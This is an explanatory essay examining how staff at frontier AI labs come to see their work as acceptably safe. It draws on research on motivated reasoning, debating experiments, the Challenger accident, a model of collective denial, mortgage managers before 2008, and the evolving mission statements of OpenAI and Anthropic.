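# How employees of frontier AI labs come to believe their work is acceptably safe

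## What does it mean to justify dangerous work sincerely?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their leaders and many of their employees have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. They continue to build it, and presumably most of them consider their own part in it acceptable. As with staff in other hazardous industries, one can ask how they reached that view and how much of it rests on evidence rather than on what they would lose by giving it up.

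The best-known public statement of the danger is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the chief executives of the three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of xAI.

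Lab staff have since become more specific. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science there (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that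 far exceeds human abilities.

### What the staff do and how the labs pay them

Capabilities research at a frontier lab makes models more powerful. Much of it concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep them under human control. The two can overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A large share of the staff do neither kind of research, and instead sell, recruit or run the computers. People from all these groups signed the July letter. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on the day the letter appeared and counted 1,134, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signatories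 include the head of Anthropic's pretraining work and a recruiter.

The labs pay their employees partly in shares, or in options to buy shares. The shares vest, meaning that employees can keep them only after working for a set period, and those who leave early usually forfeit the rest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, is unusually frank about the conflict of interest this creates in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He accepts that employees with shares will sometimes lose money by deciding in favour of safety. He thinks this applies to people in safety roles too, and most of all to the leadership, who have the most shares and the most influence.

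Money is only one part of an employee's stake. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, another Anthropic employee doubted that shares much affected their own judgement. They took other pressures more seriously: the views of the people around them, a secure and high-status job, and the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders don't.

### Sincere self-justification

In sincere self-justification, a person honestly believes their work is acceptable, but the strength of that belief depends on their stake in the work as well as on the evidence. This usually happens through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want, mostly without noticing.

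Philosophers have a neighbouring concept, self-deception, and the comparison helps to fix the definition. Ordinary deception is deliberate: one person gets another to believe something while knowing it to be false. Applied to a single mind, that model leads to a paradox, because the deceiver would have to know the truth and be taken in at the same time. Many philosophers therefore drop the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) has the example of Allison, who believes against most of the evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Allison never decides to fool herself. She wants the belief to be true, or fears that it is false, and she misreads the signs accordingly. On the account of the philosopher Alfred Mele, a person like Allison enters self-deception when her belief is false, when she handles the relevant evidence in a biased way because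 of what she wants, when that handling produces the belief, and when the evidence in her possession favours the opposite conclusion. (Mele later added two further conditions, one of them that she is aware of a significant chance of being wrong.)

A sincere self-justification doesn't have to be false or go against the evidence. This broad definition is useful for studying the labs because nobody can yet establish whether, say, Anthropic's existence makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Carlsmith's best guess is that the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. If self-justification had to be false by definition, we would have to settle that dispute before asking how anyone's personal stake affects their reasoning.

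A lab employee might tell two kinds of lie. One is to exaggerate the danger. Critics have long accused the labs of this, arguing that talk of extinction raises their valuations and invites regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The available testimony mostly counts against this. Coxon wrote as he was leaving that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen, who had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, found them increasingly frightened. These are still insiders' own accounts, some of them given to journalists, but people exaggerating the danger would more likely sound alarmed in public and calm in private.

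The other possible lie, which is harder to detect, is to call one's work acceptable while privately thinking it is not. But some employees are open about their discomfort. Swante Scholz of Google wrote beside his signature on the July letter that he worries his company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

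Indifference also differs, because an indifferent person doesn't need a justification. Carlsmith mentions someone who wants to be part of the action and reasons that others will build the technology anyway. Such a person may well believe that others will build it, but would have taken the job regardless.

Self-justification is hardest to identify when a judgement is correct and also suits the person who makes it. A surgeon earns money from operating, and the patient may still need the operation. Likewise, a well-paid safety researcher may be right that her work lowers the risk, and may believe it for good reasons. Her belief is still partly self-justification if the same evidence would leave her less confident without shares, friends at the company or a career to protect. If she is 90% confident now and would be 60% confident without those things, the difference is self-justification, even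 if she turns out to be right. A belief can therefore be true, sincere and partly the product of a stake, so the question "are they right or are they fooling themselves?" wrongly assumes that only one can be the case.

### Two beliefs that come apart

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed. Evidently, people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still differ on whether their own work is acceptable given that danger.

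Carlsmith's essay has the widest gap between the two. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that its benefits do not currently justify the risk, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He wrote all this in the post announcing that he was joining Anthropic. He also asks separately whether Anthropic is good for the world and whether his own work there would be, and he holds that a "no" to the first question would not by itself rule out taking the job.

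An employee's stake in the company could distort either belief. Testimony from Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, suggests that it doesn't mainly distort belief about the danger. He said that in general the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Senior people tend to have the most shares and status to lose, so if those things led people to play down the danger, senior employees should be less concerned. This is one insider's impression, and the pattern could also come from how the company was founded. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report of September 2026, Anthropic began when employees worried about safety at OpenAI left to start their own firm. People who were frightened at the outset may have become the senior employees.

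Belief about taking part also seems the easier of the two to distort. It depends on what rivals would do if a lab stopped, who would take the employee's job if they left, and what else the employee could have done with those years. There is little evidence on any of these. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, writing about conflicts of interest in general, argued that even honourable people are prone to rationalise when it is so unclear whether an action would help.

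### Three routes to "acceptably safe"

An employee can reach the conclusion that their work is acceptable by at least three routes:

1. The danger is small.
2. The danger is large, but my work reduces it.
3. The danger is large, but my refusal would change nothing, because someone else would do the work.

The last of these is the replacement argument. In its stronger version, refusing makes things worse because whoever did the work instead would be less careful.

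Few of the employees who commented on the July letter said outright that the danger is small. That is weak evidence about lab staff in general, since people who hold that view had little reason to sign. Google, by far the larger employer, supplied 191 of the first day's signatures, compared with Anthropic's 533. Some employees did express milder versions of the view. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he does not think the current pace of development is dangerous yet, though it could become so within a couple of years. Hubinger, shortly after his post about extinction, pointed out that Anthropic's own risk report rates the chance of present-day AI gaining such power as low. A person can thus consider the danger small for the current model and large for its successors. Both judgments may be accurate, but they also allow someone to approve each new model while fearing where the series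 will lead.

The claim that one's own work reduces the danger comes most naturally to safety researchers. Carlsmith lists what a lab is unusually well placed to do: study the most advanced models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation with the authority of a firm that builds the technology. But people far outside safety teams can make the claim too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's values, describes commercial success as central to the company's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and brings influence over policy and industry norms. By that reasoning, a salesperson also reduces the risk, as does an engineer who makes the next model more powerful. Coxon thought the reasoning had gone wrong in this way. Chivers (2026),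 in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, summarised his complaint as being that Anthropic believes it is the only responsible lab and is therefore racing to get there first.

Lab staff often use the replacement argument in their writing, saying that someone else would do the work anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories of the July letter acknowledged that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Carlsmith goes further and thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is the prospect that someone else will build it anyway. People conflate two arguments here, that a rival lab would replace the company and that the next applicant would replace the employee. Evidence for one does little to support the other, because a lab might be unable to slow its competitors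 by stopping even if one of its best researchers could slow the lab considerably by leaving.

Anthropic's official position combines the replacement argument with the claim that its work reduces the danger. Askell and colleagues call the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Each argument makes up for a weakness in the other. The replacement argument alone shows only that staying away achieves nothing, which isn't a reason to take part. To defend the second claim alone, the company would have to show that the safety gained outweighs the harm of adding another fast competitor. If the race would run just as fast without Anthropic, that harm shrinks to almost nothing and the case looks easy. A great deal therefore depends on this assumption, and Carlsmith, who thinks the bet is probably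 a good one, still counts the company's part in speeding up the race as a harm.

For decades, tobacco and asbestos firms mostly disputed the hazard of their products. An employee who accepted the company's word believed that the danger was small or unproven, a belief that evidence could in principle refute. Someone who came to accept that cigarettes cause cancer needed a new reason to go on selling them. Many AI lab employees, by contrast, affirm the hazard from the start, so an alarming test result does not threaten their justification in the same way. It confirms what they already thought, and it gives those who believe their work reduces the danger a further reason to stay. They ought to be troubled instead by signs that their lab's safety work is not lowering the risk, or that competitors would slow down if their lab did.

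## How do employees of hazardous firms come to believe their own justifications?

Signs that a lab's safety work is failing can change an employee's mind only if she takes them in. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed psychology experiments and argued that people sometimes want the right answer to a question, whatever it is, and sometimes want a particular answer. Either motive affects which memories they search and which rules of thumb they apply. For example, students who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their successes than their failures and construct a theory of why their personality suits them to study. They do not notice that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion.

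People can't believe whatever they like, though. In Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence for it. They often have to give it up when the arguments against it are strong. When they succeed, they have what she calls, borrowing the phrase from other psychologists, an "illusion of objectivity". The conclusion feels honest because they did consult the evidence, but they consulted only part of it.

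How easily people can justify themselves therefore depends on the evidence. An employee couldn't convince herself that her lab's newest model can't write working software, because she can watch it do so. She could far more easily convince herself that a rival would have behaved worse in her lab's place, and a clever, well-read person can presumably build a better case for that than most.

Kunda describes experiments in which people judged a defendant in a simulated murder trial. Those who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict to someone else relied less on first impressions. Telling people afterwards made no difference. If the same holds at a lab, a safety review would do more good when a team knows from the start that sceptics will question its reading of the tests than when the sceptics arrive after the team has made up its mind.

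An old objection to this line of research, which Kunda takes seriously, is that people may draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fit their existing beliefs. Someone who joined a lab because she thought it was careful will interpret new evidence in that light, even without an ulterior motive. To separate the effect of motive from that of prior belief, researchers have to assign the motive at random.

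### A test at debating competitions

Organisers of international debating tournaments announce a motion, randomly assign each team a side, and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments, covering 19 motions on subjects like immigration and the regulation of big technology companies. The debaters answered questions after preparing but before anyone had spoken, and again after the hour-long debate.

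The researchers measured private belief in three ways. They asked debaters how likely it was that a factual statement was true, using statements that would help one side if true. They also asked how likely the proposition side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which excluded a debater's confidence in her own skill. Finally, they had debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. Accurate answers to the first two questions improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize, so debaters had a reason to report what they thought.

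Before the organisers assigned sides, the two groups of debaters held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on which side would win. Their charity donations showed no clear difference. Neither listening to an hour of opposing argument nor raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros reliably closed the gaps. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about the strength of their side. The bias seems to arise partly because debaters spent their preparation thinking up arguments for their own side and then didn't correct for having done so, much as Kunda would predict.

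These effects are small, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Both sides moved by similar amounts on the facts, so a typical debater shifted by three or four points. The employee imagined earlier, whose stake in the company raises her confidence from 60% to 90%, has shifted much further. But the debaters prepared for 15 minutes and would argue something else in the next round. A lab employee may explain her job to relatives, job candidates and worried friends for years, always from the same side. The experiment can't show whether the effect builds up over years of this.

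Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they had to argue, which suggests that conviction helps people persuade. Recruiters and lobbyists are probably better at their jobs if they sincerely believe in the lab, so they have a practical reason to become convinced, in addition to wanting a clear conscience.

### How a practice becomes normal

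New employees rarely have to work out a justification alone, because their colleagues already have one. The management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described in 2003 how this happens in corrupt organisations. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* illustrates their account with a national pharmacy chain in the United States. Medicare, the public health insurer, was wrongly rejecting about one in ten of the chain's claims. An official had staff submit every tenth claim twice instead of disputing the rejections. The practice became routine and continued after the official left. The clerk who typed in the duplicates did not know the reason for them and saw the task as just part of the job.

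Ashforth and Anand call this first process institutionalisation. It goes together with rationalisation, the shared story that makes the practice seem decent. At the pharmacy, the story was that the company took no more than Medicare owed it and was protecting its shareholders from someone else's mistakes. Anand points out that such stories often sound self-serving to outsiders; they persist because the group accepts them. In the third process, socialisation, newcomers learn both the practice and the story from veterans they admire. Colleagues encourage them to attribute any misgivings to their own naivety. They make pointed remarks to anyone who keeps objecting, and later ostracise that person.

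Employees who come to believe such justifications need not be bad people. A follow-up article, also titled *Business as usual*, notes that the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat mostly involved many knowing participants who were caring parents, gave to charity and had good standing in their communities.

Unlike the pharmacy, the labs are doing legal work and discuss its dangers in public. But justifications may pass from one group of employees to the next in the same way. Anthropic's founders had to work out for themselves whether to join a race they feared. Someone who joins today learns the company's answer, that it is making a "calculated bet", among impressive colleagues who already accept it. Good justifications spread this way too. Surgeons learn to scrub their hands by copying senior surgeons, and scrubbing is the right thing to do. But if a thousand employees learned an argument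 from one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence for it than a thousand separate judgements would be.

### Challenger and the creeping standard

The best-documented case of a whole organisation coming to accept a danger in good faith is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Some of NASA's managers and engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that they had made a disastrous mistake but were not guilty of misconduct.

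NASA lowered its safety standard for the space shuttle gradually, over several flights. A shuttle came back with damage to a sealing ring that its designers had not expected. Engineers ran tests and thought they had found and fixed the cause. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that one fix was adding heat-resistant putty to the seal. The next flight was fine. The damage returned a few flights later, but the backup ring held. Instead of stopping to redesign the joint, NASA waived its own requirements for the rings and officially accepted a small amount of erosion. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

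In *System Effects*, a later essay, Vaughan tries to reconstruct what the engineers could see at the time and why the damage didn't alarm them more. A damaged O-ring on one flight followed by a sound one on the next suggested that the latest fix had worked. Unusually bad damage usually occurred in unusual circumstances, so engineers thought it unlikely to happen again. Once erosion had become frequent, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every safe landing seemed to confirm this, and there had been 24 successful missions before Challenger's last.

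NASA also had safeguards that should have caught the problem. Before each launch, specialists held a formal review to challenge the engineers' assessment of every known risk. But the reviewers depended on the project teams for their data and analysis, so they tended to endorse what the teams had already concluded. Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way information moved through the organisation, which concealed how serious the problem was even though nobody hid it. NASA did ground the shuttle for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it had neither the time nor the money to stop for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Staff who had followed every procedure were convinced they had done all they could for safety.

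The presidential commission that investigated the accident placed more of the blame on individuals. It found that managers had kept problems from their superiors and had taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Engineers had also warned about the cold weather before the final launch, which makes good faith harder to credit to everyone involved. Vaughan's best reply comes from what happened next. NASA moved the responsible managers or they retired early, and it rewrote many of its rules. Seventeen years later it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling foam that its staff had likewise come to treat as normal. After that accident, the shuttle programme manager said of the foam: "We were comfortable with it." If new people in the same organisation repeat the mistake, the character of the first group can't be the whole explanation. (Vaughan was on the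 staff of the board that investigated Columbia and compared the accidents, so the board's conclusion isn't fully independent support for her own.)

The same thing could happen at an AI lab. Researchers find that a model behaves alarmingly in a test, work out a plausible cause and train the behaviour away. The company releases the model and nothing terrible happens. When the next model does something similar, the behaviour looks familiar. The reasoning is weaker here than it was at NASA. The shuttle was roughly the same machine from one flight to the next, but each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last, so an uneventful release is little evidence that its successor will be safe.

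### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

NASA's history also helps explain how a company can take a risk that none of its staff would choose. One team runs the tests, another interprets them, a third decides on the release date, and each relies on the others to have done their part. An employee who objects to the result has to do so alone and make some personal sacrifice, and she may expect the company to replace her. The employees might all prefer to slow down and still not do so, because none of them knows that the others agree.

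The company's finances have the same effect. A firm can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms its own bankruptcy is as bad as human extinction. If releasing a model carries a 5% chance of extinction and delaying it carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy, the financial calculation favours release. Every employee might prefer delay, but unless somebody has the authority and information to act on that preference, budgets and deadlines will tend to determine the decision.

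Many lab employees think their company's commercial success itself reduces the danger, so they may not see themselves as going along with something they oppose. If they are right, helping the company succeed is the responsible thing to do. But people at several competing labs can each trust their own employer to use a lead better than the others would, and they can't all be right. Employees' decency is rather poor evidence about what their companies will do.

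### When denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to her colleagues, and when it makes them more inclined to face the facts.

In the model, a group of people work on a shared project. They all receive the same news about it, good or bad, and each of them either accepts bad news or explains it away. Each then decides whether to keep working, at a personal cost *c*. The eventual payoff to each person is

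θ × [α × her own effort + (1 − α) × the average effort of the others].

Here θ is the value of the project, which is θH if the news was good and a lower number, θL, if it was bad. A share α of the outcome depends on her own work, and the rest depends on her colleagues. While she waits for the outcome, her expectations make her hopeful or afraid, and Bénabou counts this feeling as *s* times the payoff she expects. This gives her a reason to deny bad news, because she can then enjoy some false hope, but she also works on something she should have dropped.

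How colleagues' denial affects an employee's own depends on whether θL, the project's value to the group after bad news, is above or below zero. If it is above zero, colleagues who carry on regardless benefit her. Their denial makes the truth easier for her to accept, and so makes her own denial less likely. If θL is below zero, colleagues who carry on do damage, and she can't face the truth without also facing the harm they are about to cause. This makes looking away more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

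Denial is therefore contagious whenever θL is negative. For the group to be able to settle into either shared realism or shared denial, the contagion has to be strong enough:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL),

where *q* is the chance, before any news arrives, that it will be good. The right-hand side is the loss that her colleagues' delusion inflicts on her. It has to exceed the left-hand side, which reflects the pull towards denial that she would feel whatever they did. When it does, there is a middle range of *s* in which people stay realistic if the others are realistic and stay in denial if the others are in denial.

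Some illustrative numbers (not Bénabou's own) make this easier to follow. Let the chance of good news be 0.9, θH be 2, θL be −3, α be 0.5, the cost of effort be 0.5 and *s* be 0.8. Assume too that denial costs nothing in itself and that people value the future as much as the present. The left-hand side is then 0.5 and the right-hand side 1.5, so the condition holds. Bad news arrives, and one employee has to decide how to take it:

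| | Her colleagues face the news | Her colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −2.7 |
| She denies it | −0.4 | −2.3 |

If every employee faces the bad news, they all stop work and nobody loses anything. If one employee alone denies it, she loses 0.5 in effort and eventually another 1.5, but gains 1.6 in pleasant anticipation. Her total is −0.4, so she would have done better to face the news. If her colleagues are in denial, she will lose 1.5 from their work whatever she does. Facing this adds 1.2 in dread, for a total of −2.7. If she joins them, she loses 0.5 in effort and her eventual loss doubles to 3, but she gains 1.2 in hope, for a total of −2.3. (Her hope is weaker than before because someone who habitually ignores bad news can't entirely trust her own optimism.) Joining them is therefore slightly better for her than being the only realist, although all of them would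 be better off if everyone had faced the news.

If θL falls to −6 in this example, denial harms her so much that she prefers to face facts even when the others don't, so sufficiently bad news ends the group's denial. But Bénabou shows that worse news can push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are tied closely enough together, because it makes the truth more frightening without making one person's own mistakes much more harmful to that person. He also finds that subordinates tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because a leader's errors hurt them more than theirs hurt the leader. He argues that organisations should protect dissenters in advance, since once the bad news has arrived, everyone may be glad to be rid of the person who keeps bringing it up.

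Bénabou expects collective delusion above all in ventures with a new and complex technology, a likely profit, a small chance of disaster and few ways out for those involved. Frontier labs seem to fit this description fairly well, yet many of their employees talk constantly about the risk of disaster. If the model applies to them, they must be avoiding some other bad news, such as evidence that their own lab is making matters worse. An employee who accepted such evidence while her colleagues carried on working would live with dread and could do little about its cause. Even resigning would not protect her from a catastrophe that threatens everyone. But this makes the model a weaker explanation of lab staff in particular, because people who have never worked at a lab face the same catastrophe and should be just as tempted to ignore the evidence. Staff differ from outsiders in having salaries,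 shares, friendships and reputations tied to the lab, and experiments have found that randomly assigning people a financial stake does shift their predictions.

### What the mortgage managers did with their own money

A model can show that shared denial is possible, but not that it has happened. The 2008 financial crisis offered a chance to check. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and the securities collapsed when house prices fell. Either the people who ran this business knew that trouble was coming and carried on for the bonuses, or they believed in what they were selling. Asking them would not have settled the question, because managers who had known would have had a strong reason to deny it.

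Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked instead at how mid-level managers in the business bought and sold their own homes between 2004 and 2006. Managers who saw a crash coming could have sold, or at least put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and nothing in their dealings suggested that they knew of any problem in the housing market. Some groups were especially aggressive in buying more property. According to Bénabou's summary of an earlier draft, the managers were more likely to buy at the peak than lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell, and did significantly worse.

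Private conduct of this kind is better evidence of belief than a statement is. An insincere statement carries little risk, and employees usually have someone to please, such as a boss, a client or a journalist. A family that buys a house at the top of the market, by contrast, bears the loss itself. The managers also had no reason to expect economists to study their purchases, so they are very unlikely to have bought houses to look sincere.

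A manager with a large bonus and a new baby might have bought a home whatever he thought of prices, though comparing the managers with other well-paid professionals partly accounts for this. The study is good evidence that the managers were not lying, but much weaker evidence about why they were wrong. They may have talked themselves into optimism because their careers depended on it, or people who were already optimistic about housing may have gone into the mortgage business.

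The same test would be hard to run at an AI lab. A fall in house prices could hurt both a mortgage manager's employer and the value of his home, so his decisions about his own home revealed what he expected. No similar decision would protect an AI lab employee from human extinction. Her retirement savings might indicate how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, but not whether she thinks her own work is acceptable, because she faces the same danger whether or not she contributes to it. What she tells a close friend who has an offer from the same lab would be more revealing.

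### How far this carries over to AI labs

The psychological findings should carry over to AI labs most easily, while the evidence about organisations needs more care. Kunda's account doesn't depend on any particular industry, and the debaters were bright, well-informed young people who were good at arguing, probably not so different from the people the labs hire.

Interviews with people who build AI partly connect these findings to AI labs. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine practitioners who design, develop or oversee AI systems. They described workplaces that put speed before ethical reflection and enforced their ethical standards weakly. They often had to defend work on fairness against deadlines and budgets, and good intentions tended to fade as a project went on. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, which changed its schedule for obvious dangers but not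 for uncertain ones. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, criticized codes of AI ethics for ignoring the psychology of the people meant to follow them, and cited research in which ethical principles had no significant effect on developers' decisions. He added that individuals can stop feeling responsible for what a complex system does when many people build it together.

Neither work is about frontier labs or catastrophic risk. Malone-Gawu interviewed only nine people, and the interviews were about bias in AI systems. Practitioners can describe in interviews a deadline they resented, but people mostly don't notice their own motivated reasoning. Those who complain about their employer's priorities have, if anything, resisted its justifications. Asking lab staff whether they were rationalising would mainly reveal how much they had thought about the question.

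NASA's engineers thought the shuttle was safe to fly, and the mortgage managers apparently thought houses were a good buy. Lab employees who already acknowledge that AI is dangerous have less need to deny the danger. The older cases give reason to expect these employees to be overconfident in their own lab's contribution and to grow more tolerant of test results that would once have stopped a release.

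Investigators study organisations like NASA and the mortgage banks because they failed. Plenty of firms must have had tight schedules, loyal staff and a comforting shared story without suffering a disaster, and no commission wrote a report on them. The case studies therefore show in detail how decent people can come to accept a danger they should have refused, but not how often people who reason the same way turn out to be right.

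## How can a safety mission make risky work seem acceptable?

NASA's managers had a launch schedule to keep, and the mortgage managers had careers that depended on the housing boom. People at OpenAI and Anthropic are under similar pressures, but they also have a moral reason to carry on, because the companies' founders set out to make a dangerous technology turn out well. If a company exists to make AI safe, helping the company can feel the same as making AI safer.

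The reasoning is roughly that a lab that wants to make AI safe, or to have any say in how others build it, has to work with the most advanced models. Those models are enormously expensive, so the lab needs customers, investors and the best researchers. By this logic, whatever keeps the lab in the lead serves safety.

The argument's premises are defensible, but its conclusion doesn't follow. A hospital needs income to treat patients, but that doesn't make every profitable procedure good medicine. The argument doesn't specify how close to the lead a lab has to be or how much revenue is enough, so employees can apply it to the tenth product launch as easily as to the first.

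### How the argument began

When OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, it was still a non-profit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but it did not explain why advocacy would be insufficient.

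In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing and start helping if a careful project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first. It would even consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. An employee who took this literally couldn't equate OpenAI's lead with humanity's safety.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how safety became an argument for building faster at OpenAI. After the company warned of the dangers of its 2019 language model, GPT-2, Dario Amodei, who worked there at the time, argued that it should build a much larger successor as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make the model safe. Some colleagues preferred to move more gradually. Partly because of the successor, GPT-3, researchers at rival labs then asked for more computing power for the same approach,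 which reduced the lead GPT-3 was supposed to create.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made an argument missing from the Charter, that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That may be true, but a lab that always works on its most capable models has little safety work on weaker models to compare it with.

Anthropic made a fuller case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which weak models do badly. Anthropic also argued that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need a large model to prove it.

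Anthropic admitted that this forces a difficult trade-off. Research at the frontier might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the best ones. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began the public release once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

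This is a good argument for not falling far behind, but it gives no reason to be in front. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's strategy "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader can pull its rivals upward more strongly. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In under four years, the emphasis moved from keeping up to the advantages of leading, while Anthropic moved towards the lead. An honest strategist might have adapted the argument to new circumstances in this way, but so might someone who wanted a reason to approve of whatever position the company had reached.

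*Core views* also shows how broadly "safety" can be defined. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This technique made chatbots far easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research, arguing that later safety methods built on it and that it makes models more honest and easier to correct. An engineer can therefore spend a year making a product more pleasant to use and count the whole year as safety work.

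In *Anthropic*, a set of published notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees will all have strong reasons to speed up. Anthropic concedes in the essay that working on AI may have biased its staff about how fast the technology will progress, but doesn't consider whether the same bias might affect their view of the company.

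### How the labs put it now

OpenAI has changed the mission statement in its official filings six times in nine years and has dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The removal is weaker evidence of changed priorities than it looks, since the 2024 sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter.

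The Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project matters more. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer give way to such a project. But OpenAI kept the Charter, including the promise, on its website after publishing the new principles, so employees who wonder whether the promise still applies can find support for either answer. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't specify what would trigger one.

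Altman also cites OpenAI's belief in "universal prosperity" to explain some of its stranger business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the principles as also serving as a justification for those decisions. Evidently, aims other than safety can also be used to justify such decisions, if they are grand enough and require a lot of computing power.

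In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman give one belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control, as the reason both to keep building and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. One belief can reasonably support both, just as a doctor's wish to heal can be a reason to operate on one patient and not on another. But the belief can't settle whether to train a particular model, so an employee who shares it could approve of training the model or of not training it.

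Anthropic's leaders are more open about the conflict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) described a "middle way" between abandoning the technology and building it recklessly, in which Anthropic would show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. Askell and colleagues go further in Claude's constitution, writing that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They still accept full responsibility for Anthropic's actions. Such candour is unusual for a company, but it can also be comforting. An employee who attributes the haste to a badly organised world may worry less about her own company's share of it.

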